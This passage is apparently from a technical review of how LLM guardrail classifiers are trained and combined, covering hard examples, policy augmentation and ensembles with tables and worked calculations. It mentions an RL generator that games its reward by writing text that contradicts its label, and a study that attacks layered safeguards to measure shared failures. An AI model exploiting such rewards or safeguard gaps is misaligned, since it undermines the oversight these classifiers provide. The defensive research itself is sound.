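Norm rescales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so the weights run from 0.8 to 1.2. If the classifier answers four times and the rescaling is linear, a prompt with three wrong answers gets a weight of 1.2 and a prompt with one wrong answer gets 0.8. The team kept using the ordinary training loss during this stage to stop the model from deteriorating.

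The table gives the average F1 over three tasks: finding harmful prompts, finding harmful responses, and recognising when an LLM has refused.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| plus preference stage, hard examples from one classifier | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| plus preference stage, hard examples from all four | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

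The full preference stage adds between 0.7 and 1 point. This is far less than the reasoning stage, which puts each classifier between 4 and 8 points above the better of two versions trained without reasoning. The smallest classifier's gain from the preference stage comes entirely from recognising refusals, because its F1 rose by 1.3 points on harmful responses but fell by 1.4 on harmful prompts. The larger classifiers improved on both. The preference stage does take less compute, at about 5 GPU-hours for the largest classifier compared with 25 for the reasoning stage.

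Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to more diverse hard examples. But the pooled set contains all the first classifier's hard examples plus those of the other three, so it is larger as well as more diverse. The experiments don't separate the effects of size and diversity, and they include no run with equal weights. A control with random prompts would be awkward because DPO needs a wrong answer for each prompt, and the classifier gives none on easy ones. Another round of ordinary training on the same hard prompts would at least have shown whether the preference pairs themselves help.

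GuardReasoner's training gives the most weight to prompts on which most answers contradict the label, whereas *Safety Through Reasoning* leaves out many of those prompts. The requirement that at least one answer match the label excludes the worst cases, but it becomes weaker as the number of answers grows. In the made-up example above, where answers match a wrong label 5% of the time, a mislabelled prompt has a 19% chance of at least one match in four answers and a 56% chance in sixteen. With such a match, the classifier would learn to prefer a mistaken answer.

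How much this matters depends on how many labels are wrong, and the team's check of their test sets suggests that the number isn't trivial. Three people relabeled a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors with its explanations in view. With the corrected labels, the largest classifier's average F1 rose from 84 to 91. That increase probably exaggerates the problem, because the annotators reviewed only cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the label, so a correction could only help it. Its explanations may also have swayed them. On harmful prompts, the corrections added 8.8 points to GuardReasoner's F1, 3.3 to GPT-4o's and 0.9 to Llama Guard 3's.

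### What a hard negative teaches

A hard negative is a safe message that resembles an unsafe one. Suppose a policy forbids helping people get into accounts without the owner's permission, and compare two invented prompts:

- Unsafe: "How do I reset the password on my sister's email without her finding out?"
- Safe: "How do I reset the password on my sister's email? She's asked me to help."

A very simple classifier might look for two features, a password reset and secrecy. It adds 4 for each feature present, subtracts 3, and applies the sigmoid function. These numbers work well if the training set contains the unsafe prompt and safe prompts about cooking, since the unsafe prompt scores 0.99 and a recipe request scores 0.05. But the safe prompt about the sister's email scores 0.73, a false alarm.

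If the developer adds that prompt to the training set, its loss is −ln(1 − 0.73), or about 1.3. Training reduces this loss by lowering the value of the password feature. Changing the value of secrecy wouldn't affect the loss, because secrecy is absent from the safe prompt. But the value of secrecy must rise to keep the unsafe prompt's score high. The classifier could end up with 0 for a password reset and 8 for secrecy, which would give scores of 0.99 for the unsafe prompt and 0.05 for the safe one. By training on the hard negative, the classifier learns which part of the unsafe prompt makes it unsafe. Training on another recipe request instead would have changed the classifier very little.

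Real classifiers have many more features but make the same kind of error. On the Taiwanese test set, 18 of the 21 false alarms from Qwen3Guard's strict mode involved political topics. In one, a user asked an LLM to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues counted this request as ordinary civic discussion. Messages like these would make good hard negatives for a classifier meant for Taiwan, although a developer elsewhere might want to block some of them.

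The *SingGuard-NSFA* data contains both risky and safe messages for AI agents, which are LLM systems that can run code or use other tools. The risks include stolen passwords, destructive commands and runaway computation. The test set of user messages covers 160 kinds of attack and contains 29,474 risky messages and 33,957 safe ones, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything.

Messages that look alike are also easy to mislabel. For SingGuard-NSFA's test sets, seven language models vote on each message, and the team discards messages for which neither label gets at least four votes. If all seven models choose one of the two labels, there is always a majority, so the rule keeps messages split four to three. It removes a message only when some of the models give no usable verdict.

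SingGuard-NSFA's classifiers reach an F1 of at least 94 on these test sets, 6 to 12 points above the best competitor. Most of that lead probably exists because the competitors mainly learned to detect harmful content rather than attacks on agents. Llama Guard 3 beat every other outside classifier once the team trained a small classification layer for these attacks on top of it. The lead over competitors doesn't show how much the safe messages contributed. Measuring that would require comparing SingGuard-NSFA with a version trained on the same number of unrelated safe messages.

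### Turning safe messages into unsafe ones

Chu and colleagues at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom did the reverse and turned safe messages into unsafe ones. They needed unsafe examples in the language that people in Taiwan use with chatbots, but had found very few. Their main source was 21,012 different user messages from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot. After automated moderation tools had scored the messages for toxicity, the team selected 930 for human annotators, who labelled 48 unsafe and 882 safe. If the team selected messages with high scores, as seems likely, many of the 882 were false alarms by the moderation tools and so were already hard negatives.

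The team asked a language model without the usual safety restrictions to write three unsafe variants of each of the 882 safe messages, which should have produced about 2,650 candidates. People checked all of them and kept 633, roughly a quarter. Labelling every candidate as unsafe without this check could have put many mislabelled messages in the training set.

TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on the Taiwanese data, raised F1 on the local test set from 67.6 to 96.5. The variants seem to have contributed little to this gain. The team trained two smaller versions on balanced data, one with variants and one without. The test set has 133 unsafe and 532 safe messages, and the published percentages are precise enough to work out the number of errors.

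| Training set | Unsafe examples | Safe examples | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, without variants | 535 | 543 | 3 | 9 |
| Balanced, with variants | 1,168 | 1,168 | 5 | 5 |
| With variants and many more safe messages | 1,168 | 15,099 | 8 | 1 |

Adding variants removed four false alarms and caused two more misses, for a net reduction of two errors in 665 decisions. F1 rose from 95.6 to 96.2, and AUPRC fell from 0.952 to 0.950. These differences are too small to mean much.

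It is also odd that the classifier missed more unsafe messages if the variants caused the change, because training on more unsafe examples should help it catch them. Chu and colleagues say the comparison isolates the effect of augmentation, but they also more than doubled the number of safe examples to keep the classes balanced. The extra safe examples could explain why false alarms fell and misses rose. The last row supports this explanation. The classifier there trained on the same number of unsafe examples and about 14,000 more safe messages, and it again had fewer false alarms and more misses. Ordinary safe data can evidently produce the improvement that the team attributes to boundary cases.

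The design may also have made the method less effective than it could have been. A safe seed and its unsafe variant would form a pair, like the two prompts about the sister's email. But the final training set draws its safe examples from messages with low toxicity scores, which seems to leave out most of the seeds. The classifier would then train on the unsafe variants without most of their safe counterparts.

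### Writing boundary cases for a new policy

Mazza and Levi, who check labels by debate, ask their generator from the start for hard examples, meaning messages close to the policy's boundary that still deserve the intended label. For each policy, they needed only a description and 10 to 30 unlabelled seed examples to produce a training set of 1,000 messages.

Training on these examples improves accuracy by a large margin. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on the human test sets before and after this training, with the larger GPT-4.1 for comparison.

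| Policy | GPT-4.1-nano, before | GPT-4.1-nano, after | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who repeat themselves | 52% | 96% | 90% |
| Employees' privacy | 70% | 87% | 82% |
| Instructions for an AI agent's plan | 52% | 93% | 80% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 85% |

However, the comparison is with a model that had no training on the policy, so the gains include everything a model can learn about a new rule from 1,000 examples. Mazza and Levi did not train a classifier on 1,000 ordinary examples that had passed the same debate, so their results don't show whether boundary cases are better than ordinary ones. They justify their focus on boundary cases with earlier work on improving prompts.

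Their results show that boundary cases are nearly useless unless the labels are checked. The classifier trained on unchecked examples scored 58%. An open 14-billion-parameter model with no training on the policies did about as well, scoring between 48% and 60% on the four tasks.

Checking can also make the examples easier. In one of the paper's examples, the rule about repetition requires a chatbot to respond in a set way if a user sends the same message three times. The generator had to write a conversation that doesn't trigger the rule. In its first version, a user asks whether adding more parts to a combined bet raises the possible payout, then whether it lowers the payout, and then whether removing parts lowers it. The judges disagreed about whether this was one question asked three times, and in the second round each switched to the other's opinion. The generator then rewrote the conversation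 so that the user asks about adding parts, then about removing them, and then about cashing out early. Only two of the questions are now alike, so the label is much more likely to be correct, but most of the difficulty is gone. If this is typical, the final training set contains fewer true boundary cases than the generator's instructions suggest.

### Rewarding a generator for fooling the classifier

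A generator that only follows instructions may not produce examples that are hard for a particular classifier. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* uses the classifier's errors to guide the generator. The classifier is small, with 300 million parameters, and the generator is a 7-billion-parameter language model without the usual safety restrictions.

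In the simpler version, the team fine-tunes the generator on the "hard but learnable" examples, has it write 10,000 new ones, and trains the classifier on them. In the version with reinforcement learning, the generator also receives a reward for each message, equal to the classifier's loss on it. For example, if the classifier gives the intended labels of three messages probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The method subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives normalized rewards of −1.0, −0.4 and 1.4. Training then makes the generator more likely to write messages like the third. A penalty for moving too far from the previous version of the generator is meant to keep the text sensible. With less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, the generator quickly collapsed into repetitive nonsense.

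These are the results on ToxicChat:

| Classifier's training data | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 68.6 | 0.737 |
| plus 10,000 messages from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 0.783 |
| plus 10,000 messages after reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 0.776 |
| the same, after a second round | 47.0 | 0.694 |

Reinforcement learning was no better than simple fine-tuning, and after the second round the classifier performed worse than one trained without the generated messages. When the team read the output, they found that the generator had learned to produce unsafe text when asked for safe text, and the reverse. The reward was high whenever the classifier disagreed with the intended label, and the easiest way to achieve that was to write a message that didn't fit its label. The classifier labelled these messages correctly, received a large loss, and was then trained on the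 wrong labels.

The paper describes a filter that should catch this. Several language models label each generated message, and the system drops the message if their majority verdict contradicts the intended label with enough confidence. It also drops messages labelled unsafe if the models find nothing unsafe in them. The vote should reject a plainly harmful message marked "safe", but it would also reject a subtle, correctly labelled message that most of the models mislabel, which is the kind of example the method is supposed to find. The team did not measure the filter's effect separately. A more direct remedy would be to reward a message only after its label has passed the check.

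The simpler version did better outside ToxicChat. Its F1 rose from 82 to 85 on WildGuardMix's test split and from 60 to 62 on OpenAI's test set. On ToxicChat, its F1 fell but its AUPRC improved, so the classifier ranked messages better but its threshold was no longer a good fit. A developer could recover some of the lost F1 by choosing a new one.

There is weak evidence that these examples improve a classifier more than ordinary ones do. The 10,000 messages from the fine-tuned generator raised AUPRC on OpenAI's test set by 0.047. In a separate experiment with the same small model, it took a million ordinary synthetic messages to gain 0.044. But the two classifiers started from different training data, and only one of those starting sets had been cleaned. The team did not run the fairer comparison, which would have used 10,000 messages from the same generator before fine-tuning.

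A filter that ignores difficulty produced a much larger gain. The team kept only the synthetic messages based on ToxicChat whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to a real validation message. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 55 to 77 and AUPRC from 0.56 to 0.79, although the classifier had less training data. The gain would be inflated if any of the validation messages were also in the test set. Otherwise, it suggests that a developer with a large synthetic set should first remove the messages that don't resemble real ones, then look for hard examples among those left.

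## Can training on altered policies prepare a classifier for new rules?

The methods described so far add or change messages but not the policy. They offer little help when the rules change, unless the developer writes a new training set for each policy, as Mazza and Levi did. Many guardrail classifiers read the policy as part of their input, so in principle a deployer can change the rules just by editing the policy. But if every training example contains the same policy, it doesn't help predict the label, and the classifier can learn to ignore it.

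Some developers therefore keep the message, alter the policy, and update the label to match. In the published tests, this usually helps a classifier catch more violations of unfamiliar rules, but it can also cause more false alarms. In the most detailed study, one of the two models did no better on new rules than it had before any safety training.

### Deleting categories

In 2023, Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on altered policies. For some examples, they removed a random number of categories that the message didn't violate and kept the label. For others, they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". For instance, a request for help with a burglary is unsafe under a policy that has a criminal planning category, but safe once that category is removed. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

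Changing the label to match the altered policy matters most. A classifier that flags all harmful content regardless of the policy will get the relabeled examples wrong, so doing well requires using the policy.

The team didn't train a version without these changes, so their effect is unknown. A test on OpenAI's moderation set suggests that the finished model made only modest use of the policy text. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's policy in the input and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. However, most messages that violate one policy also violate the other, so even a classifier that applied the policy text perfectly might have gained little from the switch.

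### Evidence of overfitting to a policy

A classifier overfits to a policy when it learns patterns that work only for the rules in its training data. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, looked for this by comparing guardrail classifiers with the general-purpose models that developers had built them from. Both received the relevant policy in their input. One test set was Aegis 2.0, whose twelve categories resemble those that most guardrail classifiers train on. The other came from financial services and has eight categories, such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. These are the F1 scores for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones:

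| Guardrail classifier | Aegis | Financial | General-purpose counterpart, Aegis | Counterpart, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 73 | 58 | 72 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 77 | 65 | 83 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma (Google), 2 billion | 84 | 65 | 82 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 84 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM), 8 billion | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

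The four larger guardrail classifiers lost 2 to 19 points on the financial policy, while their counterparts lost at most 4. (The paper's introduction mentions a drop of more than 24 points, but the largest in this table is 19.) The larger Llama Guard 3 caught 55% of the unsafe financial prompts, while its counterpart caught 83% with almost the same precision.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The larger Llama Guard 3 was already 6 points behind its counterpart on Aegis, where the policy was familiar, because it flags less in general. The difference grew to 16 points on the financial policy, and only the extra 10 points are evidence of overfitting.

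### Augmented Policy Training

The same team's remedy, Augmented Policy Training, gives each training example one extra copy with a changed policy. They started from 24,096 prompts in Aegis 2.0 and ended with 48,192 training instances. The change depends on the original label:

- For an unsafe prompt, the program deletes between one and five categories at random but always keeps at least one that the prompt violates. The prompt stays unsafe.
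- For a safe prompt, a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) tries to edit the policy so that it forbids the prompt. The model can tighten an existing category or, if none fits, write a new one. The label then becomes "unsafe".
- If the language model judges a safe prompt to be harmless under any reasonable policy, the program deletes random categories instead, and the prompt stays safe.

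The program then renumbers the categories and updates the labels. Suppose the policy has three categories: S1 violence, S2 drugs and S3 harassment. The first three prompts below come from the paper's examples, and the recipe prompt is invented.

| Prompt | Original label | Change to the policy | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether injecting drugs gives a quicker high | Unsafe, S2 | Delete violence, so drugs becomes S1 | Unsafe, S1 |
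| A list of perverse names to call someone | Safe | Harassment now also covers lists of insults | Unsafe, S3 |
| Whether it is fine to eat any animal | Safe | Add S4, ethical treatment of animals | Unsafe, S4 |
| A recipe for banana bread | Safe | Delete harassment | Safe |

The team never turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one. They argue that a harmful prompt may violate several categories at once, so a language model would have to make many careful edits to the policy to allow it, and would often make mistakes. In the example, Llama Guard's method would delete the drugs category and relabel the first prompt "safe". This needs no language model, but annotators must have listed every category that the prompt violates. If they missed one, the shortened policy would still forbid a prompt that is now labelled safe.

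The edits can also produce wrong labels. The new category about animals forbids advocating the consumption of endangered animals or pets but allows factual information about farming and hunting. It is debatable whether someone who asks if it's fine to eat any animal has broken this rule. The same language model writes the rule and labels the prompt as a violation. The team looked through the 4,788 instances with new categories and found topics ranging from manipulation (about 30%) to academic dishonesty and labour exploitation, but did not report checking whether the labels were right.

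### How much it helped

The team trained two small models, a Meta Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The table compares Augmented Policy Training with ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis and with no fine-tuning. The last column gives the F1 for naming the violated financial category.

| Model and training | Aegis, F1 | Financial, precision | Financial, recall | Financial, F1 | Naming the category |
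|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 72 | 38 | 98 | 54 | 19 |
| Llama, ordinary | 87 | 99 | 55 | 71 | 2 |
| Llama, altered policies | 87 | 90 | 78 | 83 | 39 |
| Gemma, untuned | 82 | 93 | 72 | 81 | 19 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 87 | 97 | 61 | 75 | 1 |
| Gemma, altered policies | 87 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 34 |

For Llama, the altered policies add 12 points to the financial F1 without reducing performance on Aegis. For Gemma, they add 5 points, which only recovers what ordinary fine-tuning had lost from the untuned model's score of 81. Do-Not-Answer is a set of 939 prompts that an LLM should refuse, some of them in categories that Aegis lacks. Gemma's recall on it fell from 74 untuned to 64 after ordinary fine-tuning and 57 with altered policies, while Llama's rose from 62 to 78.

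Training on altered policies helps more consistently with naming the violated category. Ordinary fine-tuning almost destroyed this ability on the financial policy in both models, the clearest sign of overfitting in the study. Altered policies raised it well above its original level, but an F1 of 39 is still too low to rely on. The larger Llama Guard 3 reached 53 on the same task without special training, so the team's claim that their 1-billion-parameter model matches or beats much larger classifiers holds for the safe or unsafe decision but not for the category.

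The financial policy was also not entirely new to the team. They used 800 other prompts from the same financial dataset as validation data during development, and their instructions to the language model listed financial services among the areas to consider when writing new rules. Tests in other fields would be more convincing, but the ones they ran contain only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100. On a set of medical prompts, for example, recall rose from 94 to 99.

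### What produced the gain

The team trained the Llama model on several versions of the data and tested each resulting model on the financial set to find out which changes mattered.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 99 | 55 | 71 |
| Aegis with duplicated examples | 99 | 51 | 67 |
| plus shuffled categories | 99 | 58 | 73 |
| plus deleted categories | 98 | 64 | 77 |
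| plus edited policies | 50 | 100 | 67 |
| plus deleted categories and edited policies | 90 | 78 | 83 |

The duplicated set is as large as the augmented one, but training on it gave slightly worse results than training on the original data. The gain therefore doesn't come from having more examples or more training steps. Most of the studies of hard examples lacked this control. The 4-point difference between the first two rows may also roughly show how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to policies. If so, the 2-point gain from shuffling means little.

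However, the duplicates don't control for the balance between safe and unsafe examples. Editing turned 7,752 safe prompts into unsafe ones, so the share of unsafe examples rose from 51% in Aegis to 67% in the augmented set. A larger share of unsafe examples should raise recall and lower precision, and both happened. Training a classifier on Aegis with enough repeated unsafe prompts to reach 67% would show how much of the gain comes from this change in balance. Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold might also achieve some of the gain, since its precision of 99 left plenty of room to trade precision for recall, but the team doesn't report the AUPRC needed to tell.

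The result for edited policies alone may also reflect a shortcut. Every altered policy in that version has an unsafe label, so the classifier may have learned to answer "unsafe" whenever a policy is unfamiliar, as the financial policy was. Adding deleted categories pairs some altered policies with safe prompts, which weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because 83% of the altered copies in the full training set are still unsafe. The final Llama model doesn't simply flag everything under a new policy, since its precision on the financial set is 90. Gemma's precision fell from 97 to 80, though, so the shortcut may have affected it more.

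Other developers avoid the problem by making labels change in both directions. *SingGuard* (2026) edits the policy for each message and relabels the message to match, so unsafe messages can become safe and safe ones unsafe. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) builds 1,908 pairs that show the same picture with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. The labels are therefore exactly balanced, and only the policy differs within each pair. *CoPE* (2025) uses contradictory policies on the same subject, such as a broad rule against hate speech that covers subtle slights and a narrow one that covers only violent threats against a few groups. This is meant to prepare the classifier for any rule between the two. To discourage the classifier from memorising positions in the policy list, *LPG* (2026) draws a new list for almost every one of its 40,041 training examples.

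### Asking about similar categories

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 3 billion parameters. With each message, the classifier gets one yes-or-no question, such as whether the message promotes violence, instead of a full policy. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

During training, the same harmful message is paired with different questions. A message that suggests setting a house on fire while people sleep gets "yes" for physical violence but would get "no" for kidnapping, so a classifier can't succeed by detecting harm in general, as with Llama Guard's relabelled examples.

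Most of the training data comes from public datasets, but 4.4 million examples were generated to teach finer distinctions. A language model is given a safe text, a target category and a similar category. It rewrites the text to violate the target category but not the similar one, then writes a question about each category. Pairing the rewritten text with each question gives one "yes" example and one "no" example with identical content.

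Adding the generated data raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 on a validation set with categories that differ from those in training. Recall rose from 46 to 95, but precision fell from 91 to 76, and the false positive rate, which here counts every wrong "yes", rose from under 10% to about 50%. An untrained version that always answered "no" was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the correct answers are "yes". A classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77, higher than the score without the generated data and only 8 points below the score with it. The data was meant to train the classifier to distinguish similar categories, but by itself it seems mostly to have made the classifier answer "yes" more often.

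The team fixed much of this by blending the weights of three models: one trained with the generated data, one trained without it, and a general-purpose model. The blend had a precision of 92, a recall of 86 and an F1 of 88.7. On Aegis 2.0, the generated data lowered F1 from 88.5 to 87.1, and blending raised it to 88.0.

The same language models generated the validation set and the extra training data, so the classifier may have benefited from a familiar style. The final test used data from different language models and starting texts. On it, the blended classifier scored 91.3, against 94.1 for a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. This is better evidence that the finished classifier can handle new categories. But the test didn't include a version trained without the generated data, so it is uncertain how much the similar categories contributed.

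### Showing one case in several formats

A new deployment may also change the form of the input. An attempt to leak private data could appear as a direct request to a chatbot or as one step in an AI agent's log. *UniGuard* trains the smallest Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 cases, each written in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a longer conversation, an agent's log, and a log of several agents working together.

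Besides the usual classification loss, the training pulls together the embeddings of different versions of the same case that have the same label. For one such pair, the extra loss is

loss = −ln(e^(*s*/0.07) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ/0.07))

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the two versions, and the sum covers the similarities between the first version and every input it is compared with, including the second. Suppose there is only one other input. If the matching version has a similarity of 0.8 and the other input has 0.6, the loss is 0.06. If the two similarities are swapped, it is 2.91.

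Another term penalises confidence that varies with the format. If the classifier is 95% confident about a case in one format but gives the right label an average probability of only 60% in the others, the penalty pushes its confidence down. The penalty is twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence.

The table gives F1 scores on three new tests. ATBench consists of agent logs, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with written policies, and DynaBench pairs conversations or other interactions with policies the user chooses.

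| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Several formats, usual loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Several formats, all loss terms | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| All loss terms, plus policy texts | 66.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

The full training taught the classifier new skills and lowered its average F1 on eight older tests of prompts and responses by only 0.35 points.

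The main training data contains none of the custom policies in PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, so the gains on those tests could mean that a classifier can learn to follow new rules without practising on any. For PolicyGuardBench, a more likely explanation is that the classifier learned to judge agent logs. The original Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 4.3, so it must have missed nearly all the violations or been wrong in nearly all its flags, probably because it had never learned to judge such logs. Most of the gain came from the training data alone, before the extra loss terms. The labels on this test are also imperfect. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduced the test, used a language model to copy the judgments of human annotators, and a second round of labelling agreed with the first 89.8% of the time.

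The confidence penalty makes a confidence threshold more likely to work under new conditions. The team set the threshold so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of development cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On PolicyGuardBench, the classifier decided 78% of cases with the penalty and 42% without it. Its F1 on the cases it decided was lower with the penalty (67 against 80) because it decided more of the difficult ones.

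The last row of the table is the most direct test of training on policies. Adding data from PolicyGuardBench's own training set raised F1 by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by only 0.4 on DynaBench, which has a different kind of policy. Training on more policies helped mainly with similar policies, so a developer who expects new rules about finance, for example, should probably include financial rules among the altered policies and test the classifier on real messages, both safe and unsafe.

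## When does combining several classifiers help?

Combining several classifiers into an ensemble helps most when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Guardrail classifiers often learn from the same data, so their mistakes may overlap. The clearest measured benefit so far is a lower running cost, because the expensive classifier is used only on suspicious messages.

### Rules for combining decisions

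Averaging takes the mean of the members' scores and compares it with one threshold. A majority vote flags a message if more than half of the members flag it. The "any" rule flags a message if at least one member does, and the "all" rule flags it only if every member does.

Suppose two classifiers each have a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. Both miss an unsafe message with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the "any" rule, which flags a message if either classifier does, has a recall of 0.96. Both let a safe message through with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the rule's false positive rate is 3.96%. Under the "all" rule, which flags a message only if both classifiers do, recall falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and the false positive rate to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

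Both rules reduce one kind of error and increase the other, which a deployer can also do by moving a single classifier's threshold. A fair test therefore compares the ensemble's recall with a single classifier's at the same false positive rate. A majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. With three independent classifiers like these, its recall is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.12%.

### What shared errors do to the gain

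These figures are too optimistic if the classifiers tend to fail on the same messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two safeguards fail together. For two classifiers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, it is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example, the probability of a shared miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The same formula works for false alarms. The table shows what happens if both correlations are 0.5.

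| Rule | Recall, independent | False positive rate, independent | Recall, ρ = 0.5 | False positive rate, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.80 | 2% | 0.80 | 2% |
| Any | 0.96 | 3.96% | 0.88 | 2.98% |
| All | 0.64 | 0.04% | 0.72 | 1.02% |

The correlation halves the recall that the "any" rule adds. It also halves the reduction in false alarms from the "all" rule.

Averaging has a similar limit. Suppose each member's score contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* scores is

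ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

With four members, the variance is 0.85σ² if ρ is 0.8 and 0.40σ² if ρ is 0.2. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so at a correlation of 0.8 the variance never falls below 0.80σ², while just two members with a correlation of 0.2 reduce it to 0.60σ². Choosing members that differ therefore helps more than adding similar ones. Averaging doesn't correct the error if all the members score a type of message too low.

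### How often do classifiers make the same mistakes?

Guardrail classifiers can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Many of those in the earlier sections were trained on WildGuardMix. Stepanov and Smechov also used part of it, and they list PolyGuard and AprielGuard among the classifiers that build on it. A wrong label or a missing topic in that dataset could cause the same mistake in all of them. Classifiers may also share a base model, or a teacher model that labelled their training data.

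There is more evidence about general-purpose language models than about guardrail classifiers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, but it could also happen because weaker models outvoted the best one. When classifiers choose only between safe and unsafe, those that are wrong about the same message always give the same wrong answer, so the wrong votes can't split.

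The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and the paper's preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

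Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much the failures of seven safeguards around one LLM overlap. Only one of the seven was a guardrail classifier. The others included a filter for unusual text and two detectors that read the LLM's internal states. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests succeeded. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice on the LLM with no safeguards, and the successes in those two runs had a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The safeguards' failures overlap, but much of the overlap seems to arise because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence.

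The same experiment shows that an ensemble's behaviour can be hard to predict from its parts. Based on tests of the individual safeguards, the full set should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Shared false alarms would make the total lower than independent ones would, so they can't explain the excess. A more likely cause is that the safeguards run in sequence and some change the text that later ones receive.

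### Calibrating scores before averaging

Averaging only makes sense if a score of 0.9 means roughly the same thing from every member. If one member gives extreme scores whether or not it is right, it will dominate the average.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 messages from seven public test sets. All six were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a number *T*. A *T* above 1 moves every score closer to 0.5. Hu fitted one *T* per model on half of the messages, which made the calibration error on the other half 2.8 to 6.0 times smaller.

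Temperature scaling can change an ensemble's decisions at a threshold of 0.5, even though it never changes a single classifier's. Suppose an overconfident classifier scores a message 0.98 and a well-calibrated one scores it 0.20. The average is 0.59, so the ensemble flags the message. If calibrating the first classifier takes a *T* of 4, its log-odds fall from 3.89 to 0.97 and its score falls to 0.73. The average is then 0.46, so the ensemble doesn't flag the message.

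A single *T* can't correct a model that flags too much or too little, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of safe messages and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of unsafe ones. Combining them would give a false positive rate of at least 85% under the "any" rule and a recall of at most 46% under the "all" rule. Before averaging such models, a developer should also shift each one's log-odds up or down, as Platt scaling does. Hu also tested four guardrail classifiers, which were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm of the kinds they weren't designed to cover.

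### Choosing a member from feedback

The best member of an ensemble may depend on the traffic. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA proposed learning which member to trust while the system is running. They trained three guardrail classifiers on the same data. Two were versions of Llama Guard, one that treated ambiguous messages as unsafe and one that treated them as safe. The third was a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that also treated them as unsafe. These are their F1 scores:

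| Member | Ghosh and colleagues' own test set | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, strict | 85 | 68 | 64 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 76 | 77 | 68 |
| NVIDIA model, strict | 89 | 71 | 66 |

A developer who picked the NVIDIA model for its 89 would have lost 6 points on traffic like OpenAI's test set.

Every member starts with a weight of 1. For each message, all the members give a label, and the system picks one member at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that member's label. It then receives feedback about the right label and updates every member's weight:

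new weight = old weight × e^(−η · loss)

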